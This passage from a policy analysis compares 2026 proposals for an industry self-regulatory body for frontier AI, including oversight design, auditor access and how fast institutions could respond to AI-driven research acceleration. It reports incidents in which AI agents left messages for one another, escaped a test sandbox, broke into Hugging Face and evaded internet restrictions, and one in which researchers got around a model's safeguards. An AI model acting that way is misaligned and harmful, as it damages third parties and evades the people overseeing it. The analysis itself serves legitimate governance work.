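An agency's power to overrule an SRO works only if the agency uses it. The SEC had the power to change the NASD's rules throughout the years when dealers were avoiding odd eighths. The Mercatus Center commentary also cites a Government Accountability Office finding that the SEC's oversight of FINRA was lacking. The supervising agency should therefore have to review the AI body's enforcement every year and publish what it finds.

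An expiry date could also force Congress to review the body. Joseph Hoefer, who works for the public affairs firm Monument Advocacy, proposes in the Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) that a mandatory AI body should end after five years unless lawmakers renew it. The body would have to show that it had not become a cartel for the largest developers. But if the body were strict, its members would have good reason to lobby against renewal. The statute could discourage this by transferring the body's powers to the supervising agency if the mandate expired.

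### What changes with a dozen members

In a body with only a dozen AI developers as members, everyone can work out who would gain and who would lose from a new rule, whereas few firms in an organization with thousands of members can predict exactly how a rule will affect their market position. A slowdown trigger, for example, would bind the leading developer first.

Suppose five developers have to choose the share of AI-led research at which a 30-day limit begins. The share is 48% at the leader, 36% at the second-place company and lower at the other three, and all five shares are rising by four points a month. The leader wants a threshold of 60%, which it would not reach for three months. Its four rivals can outvote it and choose 45%, which would stop its growth immediately.

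If AI-led research at the leader then stays at 48% for a month, the second company narrows the gap from 12 points to eight. It reaches 45% about two months after the vote and faces the same limit. The rule is therefore fairly even-handed in the long run if nobody changes it. But the rivals would gain by setting a strict threshold while it binds only the leader and then loosening it before they reach it themselves. To prevent this, the statute could let only the independent governors change a threshold and delay any loosening by six months.

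Thomas expects rivalry among developers to help enforcement, and it does give them a reason to report one another's violations and oppose secret exemptions. But it also gives them a reason to choose a measure that targets the leader's business rather than the danger. If the leader relied on research agents and its rivals on larger training runs, the rivals might agree to limit only agents.

Members have a common interest in keeping out newcomers. Suppose that reporting and embedded evaluators cost each developer $20 million a year. That is less than 0.1% of Anthropic's revenue for the twelve months to September 2026, but 10% of the revenue of a start-up that earns $200 million. Thomas replies that such costs are small compared with the cost of training a frontier model. This is true of a start-up that spends billions on training, but less true of one whose main advantage is a cheaper training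 method. The body could charge for evaluations in proportion to a company's computing power, which would remove much of the difference in burden.

All members might also prefer a trigger so high that none of them would ever reach it. Rivalry would not prevent this, since no developer would gain from exposing the weakness. A small AI body could therefore be too strict with the leader and newcomers and too lenient about a danger that all its members create. Independent governors and the agency's own experts would have to press for a lower trigger.

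### The nuclear operators' institute

A shared danger can give competitors a reason to be strict with one another. American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. They feared that another serious accident at any plant could turn the public and the government against all of them. Van Koten and Ortmann count INPO among self-regulatory organizations, although no statute gives its standards the force of law.

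INPO inspects its members' plants with teams that include staff from other operators. It grades each plant and tells the operators' chief executives how their plants compare. INPO keeps the grades private, which makes operators more willing to admit problems but prevents outsiders from checking its judgment.

Peer pressure had limits even in this industry. INPO criticized the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting the changes it wanted. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the government's nuclear safety agency, shut the plant after learning that control room operators had slept on duty. INPO then pressed the owner's board to act, and the company's top executives left the following year. The case suggests that INPO's criticism had more effect once the government had shut the plant.

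AI developers also have some reason to worry about a rival's safety failures, even if their own models are safe. After the government restricted Anthropic's Fable 5, the White House put similar pressure on OpenAI, according to Thomas.

Most nuclear operators in INPO's early years were monopolies that sold electricity in separate areas, so one operator could teach another to run a plant more safely without losing customers to it. An AI developer that shared its methods might help a direct competitor.

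Acceleration also differs from a nuclear accident because it can benefit a developer long before it harms anyone. A developer that sees a rival speeding up may worry less about a shared disaster than about falling behind, and respond by speeding up too. So INPO is a better model for exchanging reports of accidents and near misses than for deciding when developers should slow down.

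## Judging the proposals made for frontier AI in 2026

By early December 2026, Congress had not created an SRO for frontier AI. Several people and companies had proposed one, while others wanted government agencies, private auditors or the companies' own boards to do the work. The SRO proposals differ most in who would supervise the body and whether its rules would apply before a developer releases a model.

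### From an article to a draft executive order

Thomas published his first design in April 2026. In June Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each published a framework for federal regulation, and Google's framework adopted FINRA's structure under the name "FARO". In July Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, called for a standards body that the industry would fund and the federal government would supervise. Days later, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for a regulator like FINRA that would report to the SEC. The White House chief of staff was reviewing that plan in late July, according to Thomas.

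The White House was drafting an executive order, but the work stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of an article in The Information. Zuckerberg also reportedly advised President Trump against an industry standards body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more.

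In April Thomas had argued that an SRO was the most politically viable form of regulation because it offers something both to people who worry about innovation and to safety advocates. The first group needs safety advocates' support to pass a federal law that overrides state rules, and safety advocates can't pass binding rules while the industry blocks all legislation. The stalled order suggests a weakness in this argument, which is that a company content without federal rules has little reason to accept the bargain. Nvidia, for example, sells the chips that developers train on, and a levy on computing power would raise its customers' costs.

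### Thomas's designs of April and July

Thomas changed several parts of his design between the two articles. In April he wanted Congress to create a new supervising agency and have it recognize the Frontier Model Forum as the SRO. Each developer would pay fees and hold a seat on the board. The SRO could suspend a model, fine its developer or, in extreme cases, bar the developer from operating. By July he preferred elected industry governors, a levy on computing power, and an agency that handled suspensions and large fines.

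The July board would be easier to manage, because if a dozen developers held one seat each, the board would need 26 members for independent governors to outnumber them by two. That is four more than FINRA's board has. Thomas accepts that each founding developer might need its own seat for a transitional period, with elections starting once membership passed a set number. A fixed end date would be safer, because the transition would never end if membership stayed below that number.

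The July design is probably slower in an emergency. In an example from Thomas's April article, the SRO itself suspends a model that a developer released without finishing the required tests for biological risk. In July he expects the SRO to leave such cases to the agency, although the agency could also act if the SRO failed to. But the April version might not have survived a lawsuit, because courts may not let a private body suspend a model on its own.

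He also wants the agency to be able to order the SRO to write a rule on a given subject by a deadline, and to impose its own rule if the SRO's response is inadequate. This combines FERC's power over NERC with the SEC's power over FINRA, and it would give the SRO a reason to write rules it would otherwise avoid.

### Who should supervise the body

Thomas finds faults in every candidate. The SEC has more experience overseeing SROs than any other agency, but it lacks technical expertise and the security clearances needed to evaluate models for cyber or biological threats. A new agency could take years to set up. He settles on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the office in the Commerce Department that already tests models. He would turn its testing and coordination into a separate regulator and leave its standards work where it is.

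By November, the center had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. It had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Two former officials told the AP that the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that politics will influence the center's findings, while others hope that being closer to the president will bring it more money.

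The center's entire budget would pay for ten good AI engineers at Thomas's benchmark of $1 million a year each. A 1% levy on Anthropic's computing and infrastructure spending alone would raise almost 19 times that budget, but under Thomas's proposal the levy would fund the SRO. Unless the statute reserved part of the levy for the agency, the SRO would have far better staff than its supervisor. In the model by DeMarzo and colleagues, an SRO has to do very little to keep such a weak supervisor from stepping in.

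The SEC's weakness matters a little less for evidence of acceleration than Thomas suggests. Much of this evidence is business records, such as staffing figures and computing bills, of the kind the SEC already inspects. The SEC would still have to hire engineers to judge whether AI had led a piece of research or a person had closely directed it, but any agency Congress chose would need this ability.

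Thomas would also create a standing committee of the developers' safety officers, modeled on a NERC committee that can take new risks directly to the board. Safety officers might notice acceleration before any model was ready for release, so the committee could alert the board early. But the officers would still work for the developers, so the board would need a rule protecting them from dismissal for raising a warning.

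### The plans of Google, Hassabis and Bessent

The proposals from Google, Hassabis and Bessent offer much less detail about how to design such a body. In July the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* argued that design choices would determine whether a regulator like FINRA was viable and effective. A week later, Thomas found that the proposals had said little about those choices. They broadly agreed that the body should set standards for models to meet before deployment, but did not specify who would check compliance or what would happen if a developer broke a rule or disputed a finding.

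Hassabis imagines a board that includes winners of the Turing Award, the highest honor in computer science. Thomas prefers governors with good judgment and experience challenging managers, and compares the ideal governor to an activist investor. FINRA's failure to pursue its warnings about Stanford partly supports his view. But technical knowledge would matter more on an AI board, because a developer could attribute a jump in its pace of research to new chips, and governors would have to judge whether that was plausible. A board with both kinds of members could challenge managers and assess technical claims.

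Hassabis told Axios that he wanted the body to be operating before the end of 2026. Even with its long head start, NERC needed almost two years after Congress passed its statute to make its standards binding. To meet Hassabis's schedule, the new body would almost certainly have had to start as a voluntary one.

Counting on the body Hassabis proposes to coordinate a slowdown would also be a mistake. Thomas's summary of the essay covers funding, supervision and testing standards but mentions no such role. A body that only sets standards for individual models could have the power to block an unsafe release but not to tell several developers to slow their research at the same time.

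Google and Hassabis want the rules to cover foreign models. Under Thomas's proposal, cloud companies and other resellers could not offer a foreign developer's model in the United States until the SRO had certified it. For open-weight models, the supervising agency would keep a registry of versions that had passed publicly funded tests. A company that used one of these versions would have to attest that it had not weakened the safeguards. Thomas concedes that these rules would work better on businesses than on determined individuals.

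These controls cover only American use, so a foreign developer could still use an uncertified model to speed up its own research. In the long term, Google proposes that each country test its own companies' models and recognize other countries' approvals. That could cover research abroad, but only if foreign governments chose to test whether models speed up research and shared the results.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

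On September 15, 2026, OpenAI said it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies planned to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027. They tentatively called it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. As of December 4, no reliable report had confirmed a launch.

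The companies modeled the Standards Authority on FINRA, but without a statute or a supervising agency it would be a voluntary industry body. It would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and it would certify outside auditors. Its enforcement powers were still unclear in late September, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). Such a body's strongest penalty is usually expulsion, which would do some harm to a developer's reputation but would not affect its right to sell models.

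李 describes several disagreements inside the working group. Some members think the government's testing center lacks the resources to test increasingly complex models and want the Standards Authority to add its own tests. The group had not decided how to divide this work or who could join. It did not expect the first evaluations to include Meta or many developers of open models, although the standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough.

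The Standards Authority would write the benchmarks that determine which models need evaluation. Thomas left the threshold to the supervising agency because of this conflict of interest. Some people in the industry already fear that the Authority will become a barrier to competitors, especially those that publish open models.

The choice of leaders could create further conflicts of interest. The working group has discussed Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, a former White House science adviser, for senior posts. Its candidates for scientific adviser include Beth Barnes, who runs METR, and Paul Christiano, a board member of OpenAI's foundation. The group had not yet contacted everyone on its list. Barnes and Christiano know the subject well, but METR might want the Standards Authority to certify it as an auditor, and Christiano's role at the foundation would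 make it hard to present him as independent of OpenAI.

Someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum doubted that another organization would help, since companies and officials sometimes respond to worries about risk by founding one. The history of the grid is more encouraging, because NERC's voluntary guides later became the basis of its binding standards. The Standards Authority could similarly prepare definitions and test methods. Its founders might also use the time before a statute passes to shape it in their favor, as NERC's supporters did.

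### The designs compared

The table lists the main features of the SRO proposals and the Standards Authority. A dash means that Thomas and the news reports give no detail on that point.

| Feature | Thomas, April | Thomas, July | Google and Hassabis | Bessent plan | Standards Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory membership | Yes | Yes, for US developers | — | — | No |
| Supervisor | New agency | Regulator in the Commerce Department | Federal government | SEC | None |
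| Board | One seat per developer, plus independent directors | Independent majority of two or three seats | Leading scientists (Hassabis) | — | Candidates under discussion |
| Funding | Fees from developers | Levy on computing power | Industry (Hassabis) | — | — |
| Access to evidence | Test results; possibly outside audits | Audits of data, training and use | — | — | Own testing undecided |
| Emergency power | SRO can suspend a model | Agency can suspend a released model | — | — | Unclear |
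| Sanctions | Fines, suspension, exclusion | Extra tests and monitoring from the SRO; large fines from the agency | Not described | — | Unclear |

None of these plans clearly allows anyone to stop or limit a training run at short notice. Thomas's plan comes closest because it would bar developers from using a model internally until it had passed safety evaluations, but that check applies after training ends.

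### Whether the rules apply before release

A rule that applies only at release can miss much of an acceleration in research. A developer might finish training a model in January, start using it for research in February and submit it for review in May. If AI's share of the developer's research rises by four percentage points a month, roughly the rate at Anthropic in 2026, that share would rise by 12 points before anyone outside the company examines the model.

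Thomas's July design is the only SRO proposal that clearly covers the months of training and internal use before a model's release. The SRO's staff would audit how developers select data and train models, and its safety evaluations would apply before internal use. Google and Hassabis want standards to apply before deployment, but "deployment" may or may not include a developer's own use. The Standards Authority plans to concentrate on tests before release. Its incident reports might reveal an agent that broke out of a training environment, but faster research alone would not count as an incident.

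Even Thomas's evaluations could miss acceleration. He wants them to look for catastrophic dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and a model could pass every such test while doubling the pace of its developer's research. He would also restrict the agency's changes to subjects that the statute lists, so the statute should list acceleration. If Congress left it out, the agency could not add it later, however good the evidence.

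### What outside evaluators may see

A design that relies on outside evaluators depends on what developers let them see. In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's systems. The program OpenAI announced in November is narrower. It places staff from four outside organizations in the company as "embedded assessors". Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the research group Nightingale, told reporters that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

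The lack of Slack access matters for acceleration in particular, because Anthropic used Slack messages to estimate how much of its research Claude leads. Without those messages, an outsider would find it harder to check such an estimate. Apollo Research, one of the four organizations, must also involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee OpenAI has not approved in advance. This would give an employee who wanted to report a hidden speed-up good reason to stay silent.

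OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to talk to more employees, that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time, and that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet. The last point is fair. The Standards Authority could write such standards, but a company with something to hide could refuse to follow them, whereas an SRO backed by statute could require companies to comply.

### Licensed private verifiers

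California has enacted SB 813, the bill on independent verification organizations that was pending when Thomas criticized it in April. Governor Gavin Newsom has also signed AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would use licensed private verifiers at the federal level. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced an amended version on July 23, according to The Stanford Review's *INVESTIGATION*, an article hostile to the campaign for an AI slowdown.

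Thomas objects to a related idea called regulatory markets, in which government-appointed experts set the results that models must achieve and license auditors to check whether they do. He argues that the experts would have to run their own tests to find out whether an auditor's findings are valid, repeating much of the auditor's work. An SRO could do the audits itself or give auditors a set procedure that is easy to verify.

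Repeating audits takes extra work, but it also gives some protection. If a developer can choose its auditor, auditors have a commercial reason to be lenient, and a second test can expose those who are. The experts could limit the extra work by repeating only a random sample of audits. This would work reasonably well for measures such as the share of research that AI leads, where a sample of a few hundred pieces of work gives a usable estimate.

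Another proposal, called private governance, would protect a company from some lawsuits if it joined a private body certified by the government. If the body lost its certification because of one member's safety lapse, every member would lose the protection. Developers would then share a risk somewhat like the one that made nuclear operators strict with one another. Thomas points out that the proposal also allows small bodies for specialized uses, in which a member would answer to few peers. A developer could also decide that a lead in automated research mattered more than protection from lawsuits.

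### Federal bills from the developers

Anthropic has shared a draft bill with members of Congress that relies on the Commerce Department instead of an SRO. The bill builds on the company's June framework, which would apply to a developer of very large models if it earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research. The spending test is useful because it would cover a large laboratory that sold nothing. Outside evaluators would register with the department, review each developer regularly and report certain imminent risks within 72 hours, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

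The bill makes it hard for the government to stop a model. Only the Commerce Department could try, and it would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington that the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control.

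Requiring a judge's approval would protect developers from a president who wanted to punish a particular company, and federal judges can issue temporary orders within days when necessary. But evidence that AI had doubled the pace of research would not meet the conditions unless the department could connect it to one of the listed dangers. By the time it could, the acceleration might be well advanced. Baker Botts calls the bill an early, private draft, so the conditions may change.

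OpenAI's blueprint of June 2 would instead strengthen the Commerce Department's testing center. It would also turn recent state laws, including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, into federal law and then stop states from regulating the subject, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Anthropic's bill would override some state laws too. A single set of rules would be simpler for developers. But neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act provides for measuring acceleration, so a federal law that copied them and blocked new state rules could leave that gap in place nationwide.

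Tam reports in *United States* that by late November Congress had not passed any of the bipartisan proposals for audits, incident reports and emergency shutdowns. States have gone further. Illinois, for instance, will require annual independent compliance audits from 2028.

### Standards set by government

Representative Josh Gottheimer has proposed mandatory government review, and the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wants the government to set the standards. Both approaches avoid the risk of developers writing weak rules for themselves, but they would require more work from government experts than an SRO would. A testing center with a budget of $10 million a year could not do this work for a dozen developers.

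On November 18 Newsom published recommendations that address acceleration more directly than any of the SRO plans. California, not the companies, would set baseline standards. Developers would undergo independent tests at every stage of training, development and deployment, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. It could also cap recursive self-improvement, which Random Lengths News describes as an AI model designing its own successor without human input. Newsom's advisers included Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official, and Rob Reich, who advised the federal government's AI safety institute.

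The definition could make California's cap apply too late. Anthropic's own ratings showed that people were still involved in all of its research in August 2026. If the cap began only when human input ended, a developer could make its research several times faster without triggering it. A better definition would use the share of research that AI leads or the pace of progress, with human supervision as one factor. The recommendations are not yet law, and OpenAI's blueprint could prevent the state from adopting them.

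Australia has chosen a direct regulator. The government announced on November 10 that it would create a regulator for frontier AI with "significant penalties" for violations, the same day it released recommendations from its review of the Medicare portal incident. To operate in Australia, companies would have to maintain security controls throughout development, allow independent evaluation and report incidents rapidly, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). Australia's AI Safety Institute would supply the technical expertise.

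Australia's plan shows that a government can choose to build expertise instead of delegating power to the industry, but it is too early to tell whether this works, because the government has published no draft law, thresholds or starting date. Its strongest sanction would presumably be to keep a company out of the Australian market, which would hurt the largest American developers less than losing access to the United States.

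### The White House accord

On September 29 President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised to monitor its models with internal controls and to have an internal team check that the controls work. An outside auditor would then assess them, and an independent committee of the company's board would oversee both sets of reports. The accord creates no penalties and names no agency to supervise compliance, according to Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord*.

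Unlike many of the SRO plans, the accord explicitly covers training as well as deployment. It mentions cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that gain access to technical systems in unintended ways. Acceleration isn't on this list, although an auditor who examined controls during training might come across evidence of it.

The White House and the companies agreed on dates at a meeting on December 3. The companies are to set up the internal team and hire the auditor by the end of 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by January 31, 2027. They will only "aim" to have the board committee meet by then, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

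The AI accord lets companies choose their auditors. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* counts this as a strength because it avoids the problems of government licensing. Cato also expects the audits to help courts tell recklessness from an accident. Public companies also choose their financial auditors, but a separate board regulates those auditors and can punish careless work. The AI accord has no such board. The Standards Authority's plan to certify auditors could provide some of this oversight, but developers would then help decide who is fit to audit them.

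Cato also suggests that the FTC could enforce the accord, because the companies made their promises in public. Federal law prohibits deceptive business practices, but the FTC generally has to show that a company's statement was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that mattered to them. If a company falsely announced that it had hired an outside auditor, the case would be fairly simple, at least if customers cared about the audit.

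A promise of "robust" controls is much harder to enforce. A developer whose agents had doubled the pace of its research could argue that its controls were robust and that it had never promised to limit acceleration. It could also withdraw from the accord openly, and the FTC would then have little basis for calling its later conduct deceptive. For a first violation, the agency usually obtains an order against further deception and can seek fines only if the company breaks that order. The president now controls the FTC as well, so the agency might not pursue companies over an agreement he had praised.

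Cato mainly criticizes the accord for not explaining when the government may intervene, on what grounds or with which tools. This uncertainty could discourage companies from looking for acceleration. After the sudden restrictions on Fable 5, a developer might expect an honest finding of acceleration to bring another improvised order, and therefore tell its auditor to measure something else.

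## Following one acceleration signal through different institutions

In 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, and OpenAI stopped parts of its own research several times. Evidence of acceleration was not the main reason for any of these decisions, and no SRO for AI existed. But the dates show how fast government and developers can already act, and we can use them to estimate how long different institutions would take to respond to a sudden acceleration.

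### The Fable 5 export controls

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday, June 9. It shares an underlying model with Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to selected partners because it is unusually good at hacking. Fable 5 came with safeguards to block this ability. Anthropic had told the government about the release several times in advance and the government had not objected, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

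Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way around some of the safeguards and told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that officials learned of the finding on Thursday, June 11, when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it during a White House call about another subject, and that they sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At least five other companies contacted officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios.

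At 1 p.m. on Friday, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down. At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a Commerce Department letter barring all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using the models. The company could not check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone by about 10 p.m.

The government acted within about a day of Jassy's call but took 18 days to reverse the decision. Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday. On June 26 the government let a group of US organizations use Mythos 5 again. It withdrew the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often,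 so customers were still affected after the controls ended.

The two sides disagreed about how dangerous Amazon's finding was. According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, the technique gave users the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model. Anthropic replied that it exposed only routine defensive work. Every model Anthropic tested, including its much weaker Haiku 4.5, could produce the one working attack demonstration in Amazon's report. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the finding, but Katie Moussouris, the head of a security company, read the report at Anthropic's request and also thought the government's response was disproportionate.

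### OpenAI's pauses

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped from their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The table is based mainly on OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date | Event | Who had the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents gain internet access and leave messages for one another | One internal team at OpenAI |
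| July 5 | OpenAI responds to an outage that the agents caused | Security staff, whose leaders do not know how significant the messages are |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face | Apparently nobody at OpenAI |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces that AI agents attacked it | The public, but without knowing whose agents they were |
| July 19 | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate | OpenAI's security staff |
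| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI announces its involvement | The public |

OpenAI had part of the evidence more than six weeks before the attack, but the people who could have stopped the tests did not understand it. After the July outage they removed the agents' messages and restarted the tests. OpenAI eventually found out when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen login credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so because the attackers had used them (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

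Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it quickly stopped research runs in which models could execute code or use tools with internet access, and examined each type of work before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest models intended for release, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). On August 7 it concluded that its model Astra might have critical hacking abilities and slowed work on it. A White House official quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) said OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily. The company restarted its large training run on August 28, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

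In September another agent got around OpenAI's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The company resumed on October 1, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

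Outsiders learned much of this late. OpenAI announced the two-week pause on August 18, four weeks after it had linked itself to the attack, and announced the October restart three weeks after it happened. It invited METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, to investigate the Hugging Face case, but asked them to examine only the events of July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). In a separate review, METR and Redwood found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

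Developers can also assess the same risks differently. Days before OpenAI's August announcement, Anthropic argued that it did not need to pause work on its most capable models while its safeguards held, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

### Speed, knowledge and consistency

The June controls show that government can act within a day, but its main weakness was a lack of knowledge. Amazon could find the flaw in Fable 5 because the model was on the market, and officials heard of it because Jassy happened to be on the phone. A jump in a developer's research speed would not be discovered this way. In July, even OpenAI's leaders didn't know what one of their teams had seen.

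The government also seemed inconsistent. It gave Anthropic no written details of the danger, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). An administration official told Axios that other models did not need such controls because none surpassed Mythos, but companies had no published test for this. In March, the government had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over military use of its models, and Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026) reports that some people saw the June order as further punishment. OpenAI changed its model Sol at the government's request before releasing it, and both OpenAI and Anthropic called the government's demands excessive, according to Eastland and Cook of Bloomberg.

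The argument for the government's approach is that officials could not wait for certainty about a model its own developer had called too dangerous for general release. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would not have been necessary if Anthropic had fixed the flaw or paused access itself. But an agreed way to rate such flaws could have shortened the dispute. After the controls ended, Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It would score a bypass on how much ability it adds, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find.

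Export controls would also be a poor tool against acceleration. They could stop a developer's foreign employees from using a model, which would disrupt its research, but its American employees could keep running thousands of agents. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that even the June order was on "very shaky legal ground".

### A developer doubles its research speed

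Suppose a developer's records show that AI has doubled the speed of its research and that the change has lasted for 60 days. Day 0 is the first day on which the records contain enough data to show this, whether or not anyone has noticed. The delay before an institution responds has five stages:

- Detection lasts until the developer's leaders, or a regulator's staff, recognize what the records show. OpenAI took 54 days from its agents' first unauthorized internet access, on May 26, to the alert that uncovered the problem. A body that reviews records monthly would need 15 days on average.
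- Reporting lasts until the evidence reaches the institution. Without a duty to report, the estimate is 25 days, the midpoint of the 10 to 40 days OpenAI took to tell Australia about the Medicare portal. With a 72-hour rule, it is three days.
- Verification took METR eleven weeks, or 77 days, at Anthropic. The estimate for evaluators who already work inside the company is 14 days.
- The decision takes one day for an agency acting as the government did in June, or for an SRO's duty officer applying a trigger. Members of a voluntary industry body might need 14 days, about as long as the exchanges and FINRA took to agree on trading pauses in 2010. An SRO without a suitable rule needs about 240 days to write one, based on NERC's computing-load standards.
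- Legal effect follows within hours if an agency gives an emergency order. An SRO with a trigger waits two days for an official to confirm the limit. An SRO with a new rule waits 181 days for approval, as NERC did for its security standard.

The estimate of 14 days for verification is the least certain. Three researchers needed six days at OpenAI to form a view of its agents' behavior, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Finding out why research has sped up would probably take longer. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to be able to read complete transcripts, interview staff and run the models themselves, but it thinks a narrower first inquiry could establish basic facts sooner. Fourteen days would be enough only for a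 narrow inquiry.

All the numbers in the next table are estimates. The SRO in the third column already has reporting rules and embedded evaluators but no rule that lets it limit research. The agency acts before it verifies the evidence, as the government did in June.

| Estimated days | Voluntary body | SRO with a trigger in force | SRO that must write the rule | Agency with emergency power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
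| Detection | 54 | 15 | 15 | 54 |
| Reporting | 25 | 3 | 3 | 25 |
| Verification | 77 | 14 | 14 | 0 |
| Decision | 14 | 1 | 240 | 1 |
| Legal effect | Never | 2 | 181 | 0 |
| Total | 170, not binding | 35 | 453 | 80 |

The SRO that has to write its rule is slower than the voluntary body, but its rule binds every developer. The estimate for the voluntary body also holds only if the developer chooses to report and its rivals agree on a response despite the antitrust risk.

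### How much AI improves during the delay

One way to put these delays in perspective is to compare them with the growth of task length. This is the time a skilled person would need for the longest tasks that a model completes about half the time. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that task length was doubling roughly every four months. If that continues, it grows over a delay of *d* days by a factor of

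growth = 2^(*d*/120)

It would grow about 1.2 times in 30 days, 4 times in 240 days and 68 times in two years. For the four institutions, the result is:

| Institution | Delay in days | Growth in task length | If a model starts with 20-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRO with a trigger in force | 35 | 1.2 times | 24 hours |
| Agency with emergency power | 80 | 1.6 times | 32 hours |
| Voluntary body | 170 | 2.7 times | 53 hours |
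| SRO that must write the rule | 453 | 13.7 times | 274 hours |

In the last case, a model that could handle half a week of skilled work on day 0 could handle almost seven weeks by the time the rule took effect.

This calculation extrapolates a contested measure. METR, which developed it, considers results above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and its data since 2019 give a longer doubling time of about seven months. At that rate, task length would grow by a factor of only 4.5 in 453 days. Task length also doesn't measure danger. A model that can do tasks twice as long is not necessarily twice as useful for research or twice as hard to control.

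The calculation could also underestimate growth, because in this example AI has already doubled the speed of research. If task length then doubled every two months instead of four, each growth factor would be squared. This would matter much more for a slow institution than for a fast one. Task length would grow by a factor of 1.5 during the 35-day delay and almost 190 during the 453-day delay.

### Which stage matters most

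The stage that causes most of the delay depends on the institution. For an SRO without a rule already in place, writing and approving one takes up 93% of the delay. For the agency, 79 of the 80 days pass before it receives the evidence. The next table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Changed assumption | Institution | Delay in days | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|---|
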